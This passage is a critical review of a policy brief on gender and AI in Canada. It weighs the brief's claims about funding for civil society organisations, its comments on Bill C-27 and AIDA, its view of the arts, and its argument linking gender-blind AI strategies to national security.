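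They also wrote that the Canadian government supported a mostly male technology industry but gave "no funding" to civil society organisations, where most workers are women. This can only be true of AI funding, since the alliance had received grants from the Canada Council, a federal body. They recommended more support for such organisations, including access to AI and data, and investment in teaching the public about AI. The alliance could have benefited from both. The recommendations could still be right, but they would be more convincing with evidence of what these organisations achieve with the money.

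The brief also contains Goddard's clearest public comment on AIDA. She and her co-authors wrote that Bill C-27, like European and American proposals, left important questions open, such as how to define harm and high-impact systems and how to protect collective rights. The Advisory Council had discussed the same questions three months earlier.

The brief is more cautious about the arts than the alliance usually is. It agrees that art could draw people into the debate but warns that, without good practices, it could entrench gender inequality in AI. It cites Cambridge University research on the effect of cinema, which can present brilliant programmers as men to a large audience.

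The argument is weakest on foreign policy. The paper claimed that AI strategies that ignore gender would widen economic gaps, polarise societies and so endanger every country's national security. Each step is possible, but the paper offered little evidence that one leads to the next, and the case for counting women farmers correctly doesn't depend on this claim. The paper also didn't rank its 11 recommendations by priority or give their costs. A statistics office could start with the cheapest change, which would be to ask for the name of everyone in a household who farms.
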